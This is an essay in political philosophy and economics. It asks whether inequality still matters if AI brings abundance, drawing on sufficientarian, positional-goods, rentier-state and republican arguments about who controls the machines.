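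A school example shows the appeal of the idea that our reasons shift once everyone has enough. There is a very strong reason to teach every child to read. Once all the children can read, there are still reasons to care about who gets extra music lessons, such as talent, interest or fairness, but they are different and usually weaker.

Shields (2017) says that the more attractive versions of sufficientarianism reject the negative thesis, and defends principles that still care about distribution above the threshold for its own sake. Critics object that Shields says too little about how to weigh different kinds of reasons against each other, and does not show why our reasons should shift at the threshold at all. If they are right, the remaining choice is between the negative thesis, with its strange implications for taxation, and a view on which every inequality matters to some degree.

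*Why not More Equality?*, a response to Shields, distinguishes indifference to inequality above the threshold from agnosticism about it. Indifferent people think such inequality does not matter, while agnostics leave the question open. Agnosticism is sensible in a poor world, where a government with limited money and attention may have a practical reason to deal with poverty first. But that reason disappears once everybody has enough. The defender of abundance needs the indifferent view, and so cannot rely on Shields.

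### Enough of what?

Some goods are positional, meaning roughly that their worth to one person depends on how much of them others have. How much of such a good is enough therefore also depends on what others have. Legal representation is an example. If a landlord and a tenant can each spend 5 on lawyers in a dispute over a lease, 5 may well be enough for a fair hearing. If the landlord's budget rises to 500, the tenant's 5 is no longer enough, although the tenant has as much money as before.

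An absolute threshold in money does not work for positional goods, because growth at the top keeps raising the amount that counts as enough. The poorer half of the toy economy therefore can't be declared well provided for just because its income has more than tripled. This is less of a problem for food or warmth. One person having more food does not make another hungry, so a sufficientarian can still ignore inequality in food.

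Bengtson and Nielsen (2025), in *Having enough of a say*, use this point to build a sufficientarian theory of democracy. Many philosophers defend "one person, one vote" by arguing that everyone should have an equal say. Bengtson and Nielsen argue that everyone only needs *enough* of a say, and that this leads to much the same conclusion because political influence is positional. For example, a person with one vote is a dictator if nobody else can vote, and close to powerless if everybody else has two.

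They explain this with a cake. When two people divide a cake, a bigger one can leave both satisfied even if the shares are unequal. But if one of them has more votes on how to divide it, that person decides however big the cake is, and it hardly matters whether the other has 49% of the votes or 1%.

Bengtson and Nielsen also hold that people need enough of several things, and that a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another. If they are right, the argument from abundance fails, because no amount of income compensates people for having no say.

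This is also the step that optimists about abundance are most likely to resist. Many people would gladly give up their vote for Mowshowitz's $10 million a year, and it isn't obvious that they would be making a mistake. But the vote is part of what keeps the payments coming, so the trade is worse than it looks even for someone who cares only about money.

A more technical objection is that tiny inequalities of influence seem harmless. Bengtson and Nielsen imagine a country of five million voters in which one randomly chosen person gets two votes. They reply that if the extra vote is too small to leave anyone else without enough say, it is also too small to violate any equality worth caring about.

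This is persuasive for a single vote, but it means political sufficiency does not rule out every inequality of influence. A society with a few moderately influential rich people might meet that standard. Their strongest argument also relies on a contest between two people, where a majority of the votes decides everything. In a large country the rich disagree with one another, and a poorer majority can outvote them.

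Concentrated AI wealth is a better target for the theory than the random voter. Everyone might keep one vote while a few owners paid for the campaigns and ran the systems through which people get their news. Bengtson and Nielsen say that influence is what matters and that it is different from votes, so equal votes would not settle the matter. Whether owners would gain that much influence is an empirical question outside the theory.

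### Limits at the top

Limitarians hold that nobody should have more than a certain amount of wealth. Robeyns (2017), in *Having too much*, sets the limit, or "riches line", at the point where more money can no longer help a person to flourish. Robeyns argues that the cap is justified in the world as it is because it protects political equality and frees money to meet urgent needs, but does not claim that being rich is bad in itself. Robeyns (2019), in *What, if Anything, is Wrong with Extreme Wealth?*, adds problems that need collective action, such as climate change, to the uses for the surplus.

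Limitarianism, the view that there should be an upper limit on wealth, is compatible with sufficientarianism. The 2023 reprint of *Having Too Much* presents limitarianism as a partial account of justice that can be combined with other principles below the wealth limit. According to *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views*, Casal's negative thesis rules out egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning above the sufficiency threshold but does not mention limits on wealth. So a person can hold that gaps between the comfortable and the rich are unimportant and that nobody should be rich enough to buy an election.

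If AI met everyone's urgent needs, Robeyns could no longer justify her cap on wealth by pointing to unmet needs, and the cap would depend almost entirely on her democratic argument. But she sets the cap at the point where more money stops improving someone's life, which is poorly suited to protecting democracy. Influence depends on how much a person has compared with others, and her cap is the same whatever others have. Harel Ben Shahar, in *Limitarianism and Relative Thresholds*, criticises this absolute threshold and proposes a relative one, which fits the democratic argument better.

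Any cap on personal wealth would also fail to limit some of the power that AI could concentrate. Founders can control a company through special voting shares while owning a modest part of it. A cap might force Zuckerberg to sell most of his Meta stock without determining who directs the company's data centres. It would not limit the power of a government that owned the machines, where an official with an ordinary salary could have more power than any billionaire.

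### Indifferent to income, opposed to control

Step 3 of the argument from abundance treats ownership of the machines as one more luxury, like better wine. Two versions of the toy economy could give each person the same income. In one, the poorer half receives its 50 under a law that it helped pass and could defend at the next election. In the other, a single owner sends out the same 50 every year and alone decides what the machines build and whether the payments continue.

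A sufficientarian who counts only money has to judge the two countries equally good, since nobody in either has too little. A sufficientarian who thinks people need enough of a say can condemn the second country without objecting to the fortunes in the first. Bengtson and Nielsen write about votes and political influence, so applying their view to the machines requires the further premise that deciding what to build becomes a political decision when most of the economy depends on it. That premise is hard to deny if one owner is in charge of everything, but much more debatable if a few hundred firms compete under an elected government.

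## The case that relative position still matters

Frankfurt and Crisp assume that people can have enough. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought this was true of only some wants. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that living standards in the more advanced countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and that humanity might by then be close to ending its struggle for subsistence.

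Keynes distinguished absolute needs, which people feel whatever anyone else has, from relative needs, which they feel only because meeting them makes them feel superior to others. Growth can satisfy absolute needs, perhaps sooner than we expect. Relative needs may be insatiable, since the richer everyone becomes, the more a person must have to stand out.

Keynes was still optimistic. He expected some people to keep chasing wealth, but thought everyone else would stop applauding them once society no longer depended on their saving. He also thought people would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. His forecast therefore relied on a change in morals as well as on growth.

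### Fred Hirsch and the limits to growth

The economist Fred Hirsch described a problem that would remain even if nobody cared about being superior. In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), he separated the material economy, where better technology keeps raising output, from the positional economy, where it cannot. Hirsch coined the term "positional good" but never defined it precisely. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) infers from his examples that he meant a scarce good whose supply cannot increase, or can barely increase, without a loss of quality, at least in the short or medium term.

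Supply can be fixed for several reasons. Nobody can produce another painting by a dead master or another stretch of natural coast. A status symbol stops working once everybody has one. A holiday destination stops being undiscovered once enough tourists have found it, even if the beach is as beautiful as before.

Hirsch saw three possible results when more people want such a good than can have it. If access is open, the good gets crowded, as when people move to a suburb to be near the countryside and another suburb then goes up between them and the fields. If owners or planning rules restrict access, the good goes to whoever can pay most. If employers choose among candidates, as they do for senior jobs, candidates spend more years in education to reach posts that their parents reached with fewer. Much of this effort is wasteful, because everyone works harder for the same number of senior jobs.

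Hirsch concluded that while growth was bringing people food, clothing and shelter, their interests mostly coincided, and it mattered less who gained most. Once people have these things, they start to want the house near the fields and the senior job, which growth can't give to everyone. Conflict over distribution then returns because the society is rich. If Hirsch is right, abundance would make the division of wealth more contentious.

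### Three meanings of "positional"

Later writers used Hirsch's term for different things. For the economist Robert Frank, a good is positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. This need not involve snobbery, since headphones can sound worse to their owner after the owner tries a better pair, even if nobody else ever sees either pair. The philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift mean goods like legal representation in the dispute between landlord and tenant, where the outcome depends on who has more.

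| | What makes a good positional | Typical example | What could remove the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hirsch | Supply is fixed or nearly fixed | Access to the seashore | Good substitutes |
| Frank | People value it by comparison | A smart suit | People comparing less |
| Brighouse and Swift | Its worth depends on the owner's place in the distribution | Education, legal representation, political influence | A more equal distribution, in some cases |

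The definitions overlap at the top of any ranking, since only one house can be the best in town. But the seashore fits Hirsch's definition without fitting Frank's, because people enjoy the sea for itself. People will compete wastefully for scarce and desirable things even if they don't care about status, a point Tyssedal thinks economists have neglected. Curing everybody of envy would therefore not end this competition.

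The definitions also affect what redistribution can do. Brighouse and Swift argue that when the best-off have less of a positional good, those with less of it than them always benefit in at least one respect. Tyssedal's counterexample has ten people competing for three attractive jobs, which go to the three with the most education. If the gaps in education narrow but the order stays the same, the same three people get the jobs. If everyone has the same education, employers have to choose on some other basis, and seven people still go without.

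That argument is convincing for jobs but less so for lawsuits. If the landlord can spend only 5 on lawyers instead of 500, the tenant has a better chance of winning. Land differs from both because people can divide it. Taking money from the richest bidders creates no new land, but it lets others have more of what exists.

### What people say they would choose

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, tested how much people care about rank. They asked 257 staff, faculty and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent had twice as much of something as other people. In the other, the respondent had twice as much as in the first but less than everybody else. When the question was about income, 48% chose the lower income that put them ahead of others, according to Harvard Magazine.

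The amounts make a difference. The blog Overcoming Bias quotes results from a survey of the same design:

| Poorer but ahead | Richer but behind | Chose to be poorer but ahead |
|---|---|---|
| You earn $50,000, others $25,000 | You earn $100,000, others $200,000 | 33% |
| You earn $200,000, others $100,000 | You earn $400,000, others $800,000 | 48% |

The ratios are the same in both rows, but people gave more weight to rank when they imagined themselves well off. This is roughly what we would expect from Keynes's two classes of needs.

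A larger survey suggests that these answers reflect real preferences. In *Revisiting Positional Choice*, Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024) put a similar question to 1,552 people in Germany. About a third (32.8%) preferred earning €3,000 a month while others earned €2,000 to earning €4,000 while others earned €6,000. Only 16.4% chose to owe more in order to have less debt than others, but for a child's IQ, more people chose the higher rank than the higher score. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank for everything except debt, as we would expect if the question measures concern for relative position.

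These results give some support to both sides. A large minority would give up a good deal of money to stay ahead of others, but in both surveys that report the split, more people chose the extra money. The gaps in the surveys were also tiny compared with those in the toy economy, where the richer half ends up with 199 times as much as the poorer half. And respondents had to assume that prices were the same in both worlds. That isolates concern about rank, but it removes Hirsch's problem, which is that when others earn four times as much, they bid up the price of the house you want.

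### Land in the toy economy

Suppose the toy economy has 100 plots of land where people want to live, and everyone spends 20% of their income on renting land. Before the boom, the poorer half spends 3 of the country's total of 20 on rent and gets 15 plots. Afterwards it spends 10, but gets only half a plot because the richer half spends 1,990.

| | Before | After | After, with a 1% levy paid out equally |
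|---|---|---|---|
| Poorer half's income | 15 | 50 | 99.5 |
| Rent for one plot | 0.2 | 20 | 20 |
| Plots the poorer half can rent | 15 | 0.5 | about 1 |
| Left for everything else | 12 | 40 | about 80 |

The poorer half's income more than triples, but its share of the land falls from 15% to 0.5%. The levy, which seemed to improve absolute welfare so much for its cost, raises that share only to about 1%. The choice of 20% doesn't affect these shares, because the two halves divide the land in proportion to their incomes as long as both spend the same fraction of income on it. To get its 15 plots back, the poorer half would need 15% of total income again, which would take a levy of about 29%.

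The bottom row supports the optimists. After the boom, the poorer half can buy more than three times as much of everything except land, and more than six times as much with the levy. Someone who cares mostly about medicine, food and travel has gained a great deal.

The richer half may also spend a smaller fraction of its income on land, since a family can use only so many houses. If it spent 2% while the poorer half still spent 20%, the poorer half would get about 4.8 plots. The poorer half would keep all 15 only if the richer half spent less than 0.6%. Not all land is scarce, either. People compete for particular places, as Trammell and Patel's example of 400 acres of Montana pasture for the price of an ordinary house illustrates. A family willing to live anywhere could do very well in this economy, especially if cheap robots built the roads and hospitals, but a family that wanted to stay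 near its relatives in a popular city could not.

### Who collects the rent on what stays scarce

The toy example assumes that rents rise as fast as income. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, shows with a formal model that AI could also make rents fall. Song's economy contains a good that machines make ever more cheaply, a good in fixed supply such as land, and everything else. The total rent on land is

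rent = (β/γ) × (M − qX)

M is the economy's stock of ordinary resources, and qX is the part used to make the automated good. β measures how strongly people want land, and γ measures how strongly they want everything else.

Suppose M is 100 and people want land and everything else equally, so β/γ is 1. If 60 goes into the automated good, rent is 40. If machines then improve so much that 20 is enough to make all the automated goods people want, 80 is left to spend on other things and rent doubles to 80. But if lower prices make people want so much more that the automated sector absorbs 80, rent falls to 20. Whether rent rises or falls depends on how quickly people tire of extra machine-made goods.

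A low price is therefore not enough to make a good abundant in Song's sense. Meeting all the demand for it must also take a vanishing share of resources. The castles Musk promises everyone could be cheap without being abundant if people kept asking for bigger ones. If they stopped, their money would go to whoever owned the best sites.

Ownership of those sites matters as much as income. In Song's model, a person's share of the land they use is a weighted average of their share of other purchasing power and their share of land ownership. Suppose the poorer half of the toy economy owned 15 of the 100 plots and received 0.5% of all other income. Its plots would bring in 300 a year, raising its total income to 340, enough to use 3.4 plots while renting out the rest. Even without the 1% levy, that is more than three times the land the levy would give it. Widely shared rent can offset part of the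 loss that high rents cause. The poorer half's income of 50 in the original example is possible only if it owns almost no land.

Song adds that owners of computing power may not enjoy such lasting rents. If each chip does more useful work every year, even a fixed stock of chips can stop being scarce. The rent lasts only while demand keeps reaching the limit of what the chips can produce. Song tests this on simulated economies with competitive markets and a single fixed good, so the model helps identify what to measure but doesn't predict where rents will go.

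Human attention could also stay scarce, and workers would then collect some of the income. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because a human provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality and handmade goods. He points to Starbucks, which automated more of its coffee-making, decided this had been a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per shop.

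Imas argues that demand for this sector is hard to satisfy because people want what others can't have. In an experiment with Kristóf Madarász, people offered roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that the experimenters would randomly exclude some others from getting it. The participants were anonymous, so they could not have been showing off. His work on art prints suggests that AI weakens this effect. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas described a larger contrast to Patel, in which the AI print lost no value when copies existed.

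If Imas is right, the desire for exclusivity that Hirsch blamed for frustration would also keep people in work. A richer half that wanted human-made things would have to pay the poorer half to make them. But the same experiments imply that buyers value these things partly because other people go without them, so the relational sector would spread income but leave some of Hirsch's frustration in place. Workers might not receive all of that income either, because, as Imas notes, a tailor or teacher may still work for a company that owns the business. He does not claim that labour's total share of income will not fall.

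Trammell doubts that the sector would stay large, again because people keep inventing new things to buy. In a comment on the essay, he adds that billionaires' spending today is a poor guide to how everyone will spend later, just as a rich man's budget in medieval England would have revealed little about an ordinary American's today. More inventions might also ease the competition for status by giving people more things to compete over, but they would not help anyone who wanted a particular stretch of coast.

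### Many contests, and fortunes nobody sees

Some writers accept that people care about rank but doubt that this leads to conflict. Will Wilkinson argued that people can escape contests for position because new dimensions of status can multiply without limit, a view Farrell (2006) disputed in *Class, Flatus, Parties*. Only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth by income, but others can be the best chess player in the club or the most admired gardener in the street. A Cato Institute reply to Farrell gives the example of a star quarterback at a Texas high school who feels on top of the world. It makes no difference to him that the professional quarterback Peyton Manning is richer and more famous, because the two are never in the same room.

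In *Polycentric status contests* (2026), Vlad Tarko models how suppliers respond when the price of status rises. He finds that markets tend to break the most damaging contests into competing hierarchies and turn some of them into contests for prestige that benefit other people. He argues that governments often do the reverse by propping up a single hierarchy.

This argument answers Frank well, and also the part of Hirsch about status symbols. When membership of one club gets too expensive, somebody can start another. But nobody can create more Mediterranean coast, and the chess champion and the gardener still bid against the richer half for housing. The argument also assumes that people are free to set up rival hierarchies. If a few owners decided who got access to the machines, their favour might be one kind of status that everybody wanted.

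Experimental evidence suggests that distant wealth bothers people less than the wealth of those around them. Xu, Metsälampi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Reference Groups Matter and How?*, surveyed about 6,600 Finns aged 35 to 45 and told randomly chosen groups how their income ranked among people of the same age, education, occupation or municipality, or among all adults in Finland. Learning their rank within a narrower group clearly changed people's satisfaction with their income, while learning their national rank had a small effect that could have been chance. When allowed to choose, people most often asked about their own occupation and seldom about the whole country.

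So a society might tolerate a handful of trillionaires more easily than a pay gap within an office. But the experiment tested only what people learned about their own position, so it provides little evidence about how Finns would react to fortunes that kept appearing in the news. More importantly, rising land prices can force tenants to move even if they have never heard of the rich people outbidding them.

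### Better things or power over others?

Losing a contest for position does not always put a person in someone else's power. *Priority and Position* (Freiman 2014) recounts that the opera singer Maria Callas insisted that any opera house employing her pay her a dollar more than its next best-paid singer. Only one singer could be the best paid, but the extra dollar did not let Callas tell the others what to sing. Similarly, the owner of a private beach can keep other people off it without having any say over the rest of their lives. If all positional competition were like this, it would cause disappointment and waste, and Mowshowitz could fairly answer that people with $10 million a year can live with disappointment.

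Owning scarce things that other people need can give the owner power over them. A landlord who owns one house among thousands has little hold over a tenant who can move next door, but one who owns every house within reach of the hospital can set conditions as well as rents, and might refuse to house somebody who had criticised him. A higher income helps a tenant much less in the second case, because there is nobody else to rent from. Song acknowledges this limit of the rent model, which counts the income an asset brings in, although the right to control the asset can matter beyond that income.

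The philosopher John Rawls and others worried about the same thing in politics. In Freiman's account of their argument, in *Equal Political Liberties*, wealthy people who pay for lobbyists, campaigns and publicity reduce the worth of everyone else's political rights. Suppose each half of the toy economy spends 1% of its income on politics. The poorer half's spending rises from 0.15 to 0.5, but its share of all political spending falls from 15% to 0.5%, exactly as its share of the land did. Money may not buy influence as reliably as it buys land. But losing a political contest is harder to escape than being outbid for a house by the sea, because the losers have to obey the laws that the winners wanted.

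## The case that control matters more than income

Suppose the owners of the machines paid everyone a comfortable income, and nobody minded that the owners had more. Two objections would remain. Some writers predict that the payments would stop, because people who control everything have little reason to support people they don't need. Others think it wrong for anyone to live on payments that somebody else could stop, even if the payments never stop. A long record of generous rulers would weaken the prediction but not answer the moral objection.

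### The intelligence curse

In April 2025, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine named the prediction the "intelligence curse". They assume that governments and companies look after people mainly out of self-interest, because people bring in money as taxpayers or workers and can threaten a ruler's hold on power by voting or revolting.

A government that depends on income tax gains when its people earn more, so it has a selfish reason to pay for schools and roads, run courts that enforce contracts, and provide a safety net for anyone who risks starting a business. People who can read, travel and go to court are also better able to make demands. Similarly, Silicon Valley firms have offered engineers free meals and laundry because the engineers could otherwise leave for a competitor.

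If machines did nearly all the work, government revenue would come from the companies that owned them. In 2022 corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would see a rise in the corporate share towards those levels as a sign that the curse had begun. A school would then cost the government money without bringing any in. Parents might still prefer human teachers, as Imas expects, but that would give the government no financial reason to hire any.

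The nearest precedents are rentier states, which live mainly on rents such as oil revenue rather than on taxing their people's work. Their treatment of citizens has varied widely. Drago and Laine expect AI to create worse incentives than oil. Oil runs out, so a far-sighted oil state has reason to prepare its people for other work, and it still needs people to staff its army and ministries. AI does not run out and could do those jobs. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that contributed to their argument, describes one possible result as a static society with a "locked-in ruling caste".

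The argument gives a good reason why a government might lose interest in how productive its people are. But people can vote without a job, so it is less clear why elected politicians would ignore them. The prediction is incomplete without an account of how people could also lose their political power.

### How a state could stop needing its people

*Position* (2026), which proposes taxing AI by the token, the unit used to measure the text that models process, warns of the "gradual disempowerment" of citizens. The term comes from the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that states stay responsive partly because of elections and partly because they need ordinary people to fund, defend and run them, and those people can withhold their help. AI could remove each of these needs.

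A government that mistreats workers loses tax revenue when they strike, emigrate or hide their earnings. If its taxes came from five AI companies, it would need to stay on good terms with those companies instead, and workers' leverage would pass to the companies' owners.

Rulers who want to crush a protest also need people willing to do it. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow could not get their forces to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Soldiers and police officers have consciences, and they often have relatives in the crowd. An automated force would refuse an order only if somebody had designed it to. Scott Alexander, on Astral Codex Ten, is not optimistic that AI companies will let an AI act on its own moral judgement, because it is always in a company's interest for its AI to follow the company instead.

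Governments rely on officials to carry out orders, and officials can delay those orders, leak them or resign. If a minister wanted to cut off payments to the government's critics, hundreds of people might have to compile the list, change the records and answer the complaints. Software could do all of this in an afternoon, and nobody outside the minister's office would need to know.

Nobody has to plan this. An army buys drones so that fewer of its soldiers die, and a tax office automates its work because people hate waiting. Competition also encourages this, since a country that insisted on human soldiers and officials might fall behind one that did not. In *Extinction-level capitalism*, the lawyer and programmer Matthew Butterick likewise expects AI to erode liberal democracy without malicious actors or malfunctions, even while it makes people materially better off.

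Voters might not object to concentrated control of AI. Kulveit (2026), in *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens*, compares people living alongside far more capable AI systems to small children. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most mental work.) Parents can change what a five-year-old wants, sometimes by pressure but often by pointing out consequences. If AI systems could do the same to adults, whoever controlled the systems might win elections without rigging them. Kulveit suggests that the law could protect adults' minds much as it now protects children from some kinds of influence, but does not know whether that would work.

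A state might draw its revenue from machines, and so no longer need taxpayers, while still relying on human soldiers, police officers, judges and civil servants. These people and their families would receive payments too, so they would have good reason to disobey a ruler who tried to end the payments. The prediction is much weaker for a state that automates only its economy than for one that also automates its army and administration.

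### Why a promise to share is hard to believe

A ruler who promises to share struggles to make the promise believable when nothing will force them to keep it. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson have studied this difficulty, which is called a commitment problem.

Suppose a hungry crowd surrounds a palace, and the king promises it bread every year if it goes home. A year later the crowd is gone, so he has no reason to send more. People who foresee this will expect only one year's bread. Acemoglu and Robinson use this reasoning to explain why elites in several Western countries extended the vote in the nineteenth century. The vote let poorer people influence taxes even in years when they posed no threat.

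*Crisis without Collapse* (2026) restates the theory as a game. The elite chooses how much to redistribute, and everyone else chooses whether to revolt. The elite pays just enough to make a revolt not worthwhile, so none happens. But the threat of revolt comes and goes, so people need institutions that keep the payments coming when it fades. In this theory the welfare state is such a "commitment technology". These institutions include the vote, social rights in a constitution, and automatic stabilisers, such as unemployment spending that rises in a recession without a new decision.

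A small calculation shows how automation could upset the bargain. Measure everything as a percentage of what the rulers own. A payment to the public costs them 1 a year. If they refuse to pay, they run a 2% risk of losing everything, or 100. Refusing therefore costs them 2 on average, so they pay. Automated security then cuts the risk to 0.5%. Refusing now costs only 0.5 on average, and selfish rulers would stop paying. In general, rulers keep paying as long as

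p × L + g ≥ c

Here p is the risk of losing power if they refuse, L is what they would lose, and c is the cost of the payment. Goodwill, g, is the amount they would give up for other people's sake if nobody threatened them. In the example, goodwill has to cover the missing 0.5.

As with the levy, growth makes a fixed payment cheaper. If the rulers' wealth grew tenfold, the cost would fall from 1 to 0.1.

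| Risk of losing everything by refusing | Average cost of refusing | Goodwill needed when the payment costs 1 | Goodwill needed when the payment costs 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | none | none |
| 0.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 | none |
| 0.05% | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |

After tenfold growth, even selfish rulers would keep paying if the risk were 0.5%. If the risk fell to zero, they would need only a little generosity, like that of someone with a million dollars who gives away a thousand a year. But if people want a fixed share of the economy, the payment would still cost 1%.

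The disagreement is about how far people can rely on goodwill. Mowshowitz expects that most small groups that gained control would redistribute some wealth but keep control. He also agrees with the economist Paul Novosad that public support for a generous welfare state seems to be shrinking. He hopes abundance would reverse this, but only up to a point.

Goodwill also has to last from one ruler to the next. If each new ruler has a 98% chance of being generous, whatever the previous one was like, the chance that fifty in a row are all generous is about 36%. An ungenerous ruler might cut the payments for only a few years, but people with no wages, land or savings might not survive those years.

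Rulers can also misjudge the danger they are in. *Crisis without Collapse* proposes adding this to the theory, so that an elite unsure how much people will tolerate sometimes pays them too little and faces a revolt. That uncertainty might make cautious rulers pay more than the minimum, but rulers with a dependable robot army would have less need to be cautious.

The theory gives people a reason to act while they still have leverage. *Position* urges governments to tax AI before they lose the incentive to look after their citizens. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to speed up research dramatically. They think that speedup could produce a century of technological progress in a decade.

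Acting early would not be enough, because an elite can also take the vote away. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, it can do so through a coup, which becomes more tempting the more redistribution costs the elite. Abundance would reduce the temptation if voters asked only for a fixed standard of living, but an automated army would make a coup easier. *Crisis without Collapse* argues that the level of redistribution does not hold without continuing political work.

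### What pensioners and disabled people show

Rich countries already support millions of people whose labour they do not need. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, note that essentially every developed country makes large transfers to destitute, disabled and especially elderly people, and they see no law of nature that would stop these transfers from continuing indefinitely. If one rich citizen cheats on his taxes, the others in effect organise against him by funding the legal system that forces him to pay. They keep paying their own taxes because the same system would force them to if they stopped.

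This is good evidence against a crude version of the intelligence curse, in which a state spends money only on people who will pay it back. The clearest example is someone with a severe disability who has never worked and never will. Pensioners are a less clear example, since they vote in large numbers and most of them paid taxes for decades. Younger workers also expect to need pensions themselves. If a government stopped paying pensions, its soldiers and tax officials would see their own parents lose their income, and would know that they would have no pension either.

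Pensioners therefore have many protectors whom the state still needs. Their example shows that a group can live well without doing useful work while others work. We can't infer much from it about a country where nobody's work is useful, because no such country has existed.

Trammell and Patel argue that, as long as democracy lasts, full automation would make redistribution easier, because governments would no longer have to let people keep much of what they earn to encourage hard work. Pensions now come partly out of the wages of people who might prefer to keep the money, and voters tend to see income from capital, especially inherited capital, as less deserved than wages.

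Trammell and Ho nevertheless understand why people want a stronger guarantee. The owners of the robots could sustain universal payments without any government policy, through incentives like those that make people pay their taxes. Each owner would make an annual gift to the public because the other owners would refuse to deal with anyone who did not. A shock or renegotiation among the owners could end the custom, and Trammell and Ho know of nobody who proposes relying on it.

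Pensioners are safer than people who receive such gifts because they can vote and go to court. How much this protects them depends on whether the people who control the machines would still have to obey votes and court rulings.

### Could the power to disrupt replace the power to strike?

Trammell and Patel accept that democracy may have spread because factories gave economic power to large numbers of workers who could easily organise. But they argue that workers would not necessarily lose political power if they were no longer needed. In their view, a group can have power by being necessary for production or by being "sufficient for destruction", and the ability to destroy may remain widespread after the ability to produce has become concentrated.

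They give the example of a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They don't recommend this, but use it to show that technology alone does not decide who has leverage. They would like a political system that gives ordinary people enough power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. They compare this power with physical fitness, which used to be a by-product of work. When work stopped keeping people fit, the remedy was to go to the gym.

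In an answer that Mowshowitz passes on, Kulveit expects that if machines completely replace human labour, the human share of capital will fall to zero, and with it the human share of useful capacity for violence. People's threats would then stop working, and they would lose control of the state. Kulveit's own essay adds that savings would be no safer. A property right is often just a row in a database that a state or company runs, and it holds only as long as the state has a monopoly on violence, can monitor what people do, and is willing to enforce the right independently. Kulveit names Trammell and Patel's essay among the works whose approach he criticises. That is somewhat harsh, since they warn readers not to assume that democracy will survive by default and concede that a robotic army could make revolutions much easier to suppress.

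Kulveit's answer only partly addresses the argument about destruction. If attack takes far fewer resources than defence, a group can do great harm with only a tiny share of the world's weapons, which is why a virus is frightening.

But a virus is a poor substitute for a strike. A strike mostly hurts its targets and stops when the two sides agree, whereas an epidemic would also hurt the threatener's own friends, so most people would never carry out the threat. Rulers would know this, and only the few people reckless enough to be believed would have leverage. Everyone else would want the police to stop them, and the surveillance required would strengthen the rulers. If people are to keep some power to disrupt, they would need something closer to a strike, such as a legal right to switch off machines they own, which Trammell and Ho use as an extreme example of direct control of capital.

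### Why a kind ruler might still do wrong

All the arguments so far are about whether the payments would last. The philosopher Philip Pettit would object to the arrangement even if they were certain to last. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defends an old idea of freedom as the absence of domination. Domination means being subject to someone's power to interfere at will, even if they never use it.

His standard example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes with him. Pettit argues that this slave is unfree, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master lets him. If freedom only meant that nobody interferes, the slave would count as free. Yet he has to watch the master's moods and would be wise to flatter him, whereas free people can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

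A person who lived on 50 a year from a single owner might be in a similar position. She might hesitate to sign a petition against the owner, or to report that one of the owner's factories was polluting a river, even if the owner never threatened her or cut her income and sincerely wanted her to speak up.

This objection does not apply to all payments or to the state. A democratic government interferes with people when it taxes them, but in Pettit's view it does not dominate them as long as they control it together on equal terms. A pensioner with a legal right to her pension, a vote and access to a court is therefore in a different position from someone who gets the same amount from a benefactor. Pettit has defended a basic income as a right, partly because a worker with a secure income can leave a bad boss.

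Most adults today depend on an employer, and many put up with orders they resent because they need the wages. Universal payments could free them from this, which is an important point in favour of abundance. But an employee can look for another employer, while someone who depends on the only owner of the machines has nobody else to turn to. Whether people would be freer after full automation depends partly on how many independent sources of income they could choose from.

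Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend a rival account of freedom, reply that a person's freedom depends on how likely interference is. If a master were certain never to interfere, the slave would lose little freedom by having a master. Real masters are dangerous because nobody can be certain that they won't interfere. If Carter and Kramer are right, the moral objection adds little to the prediction, and the main question is again how far people can rely on goodwill.

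Pettit has a good answer to the view that freedom depends only on the likelihood of interference. On that view, a slave could make himself freer by grovelling, because a flattered master is less likely to interfere. It seems wrong to call that a gain in freedom.

Pettit's view has its own problem. A large enough group of citizens could always gang up on anyone, so nobody can be completely safe from domination. Domination makes more sense as a matter of degree, and a single owner who commands an automated army would be near the extreme.

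### Equal standing and the ownership of machines

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson reaches a similar conclusion in her 1999 paper *What Is the Point of Equality?* She argues that egalitarians had focused too much on compensating people for bad luck, and that they should aim to end oppression and create a society whose members treat one another as equals. In her view, people need goods such as food, education and medical care partly because they cannot take part as equals without them.

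Anderson does not find income gaps especially troubling in themselves once everyone has enough to function as an equal citizen. This puts her close to the sufficientarians, but her standard of enough includes a person's standing with others. She could accept a society in which one family owned vastly more than everyone else, as long as it could not use its wealth to command them. But she would reject one in which people were dependants with no say in the rules they lived by, even if they were well fed.

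Anderson's book *Private Government* (2017) shows how this can happen without any change in the law. She compares many American employers to unelected governments because employers can regulate what workers wear, when they speak and sometimes what they do outside work. A company that provided people's income, housing and medical care could impose similar rules on everyone who relied on it, and each rule might look like an ordinary condition of service.

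John Rawls applied the same worry to economic systems. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001) he distinguished welfare-state capitalism from property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade. Both have private property and markets. Welfare-state capitalism lets a small class own most of the productive assets, then uses taxes to bring everyone up to a decent minimum. A property-owning democracy spreads the assets, including education and skills, so that people start out able to manage their own affairs. Rawls preferred it partly because it stops a small part of society from controlling the economy and, through it, politics. He thought a democratic form of socialism might also be just.

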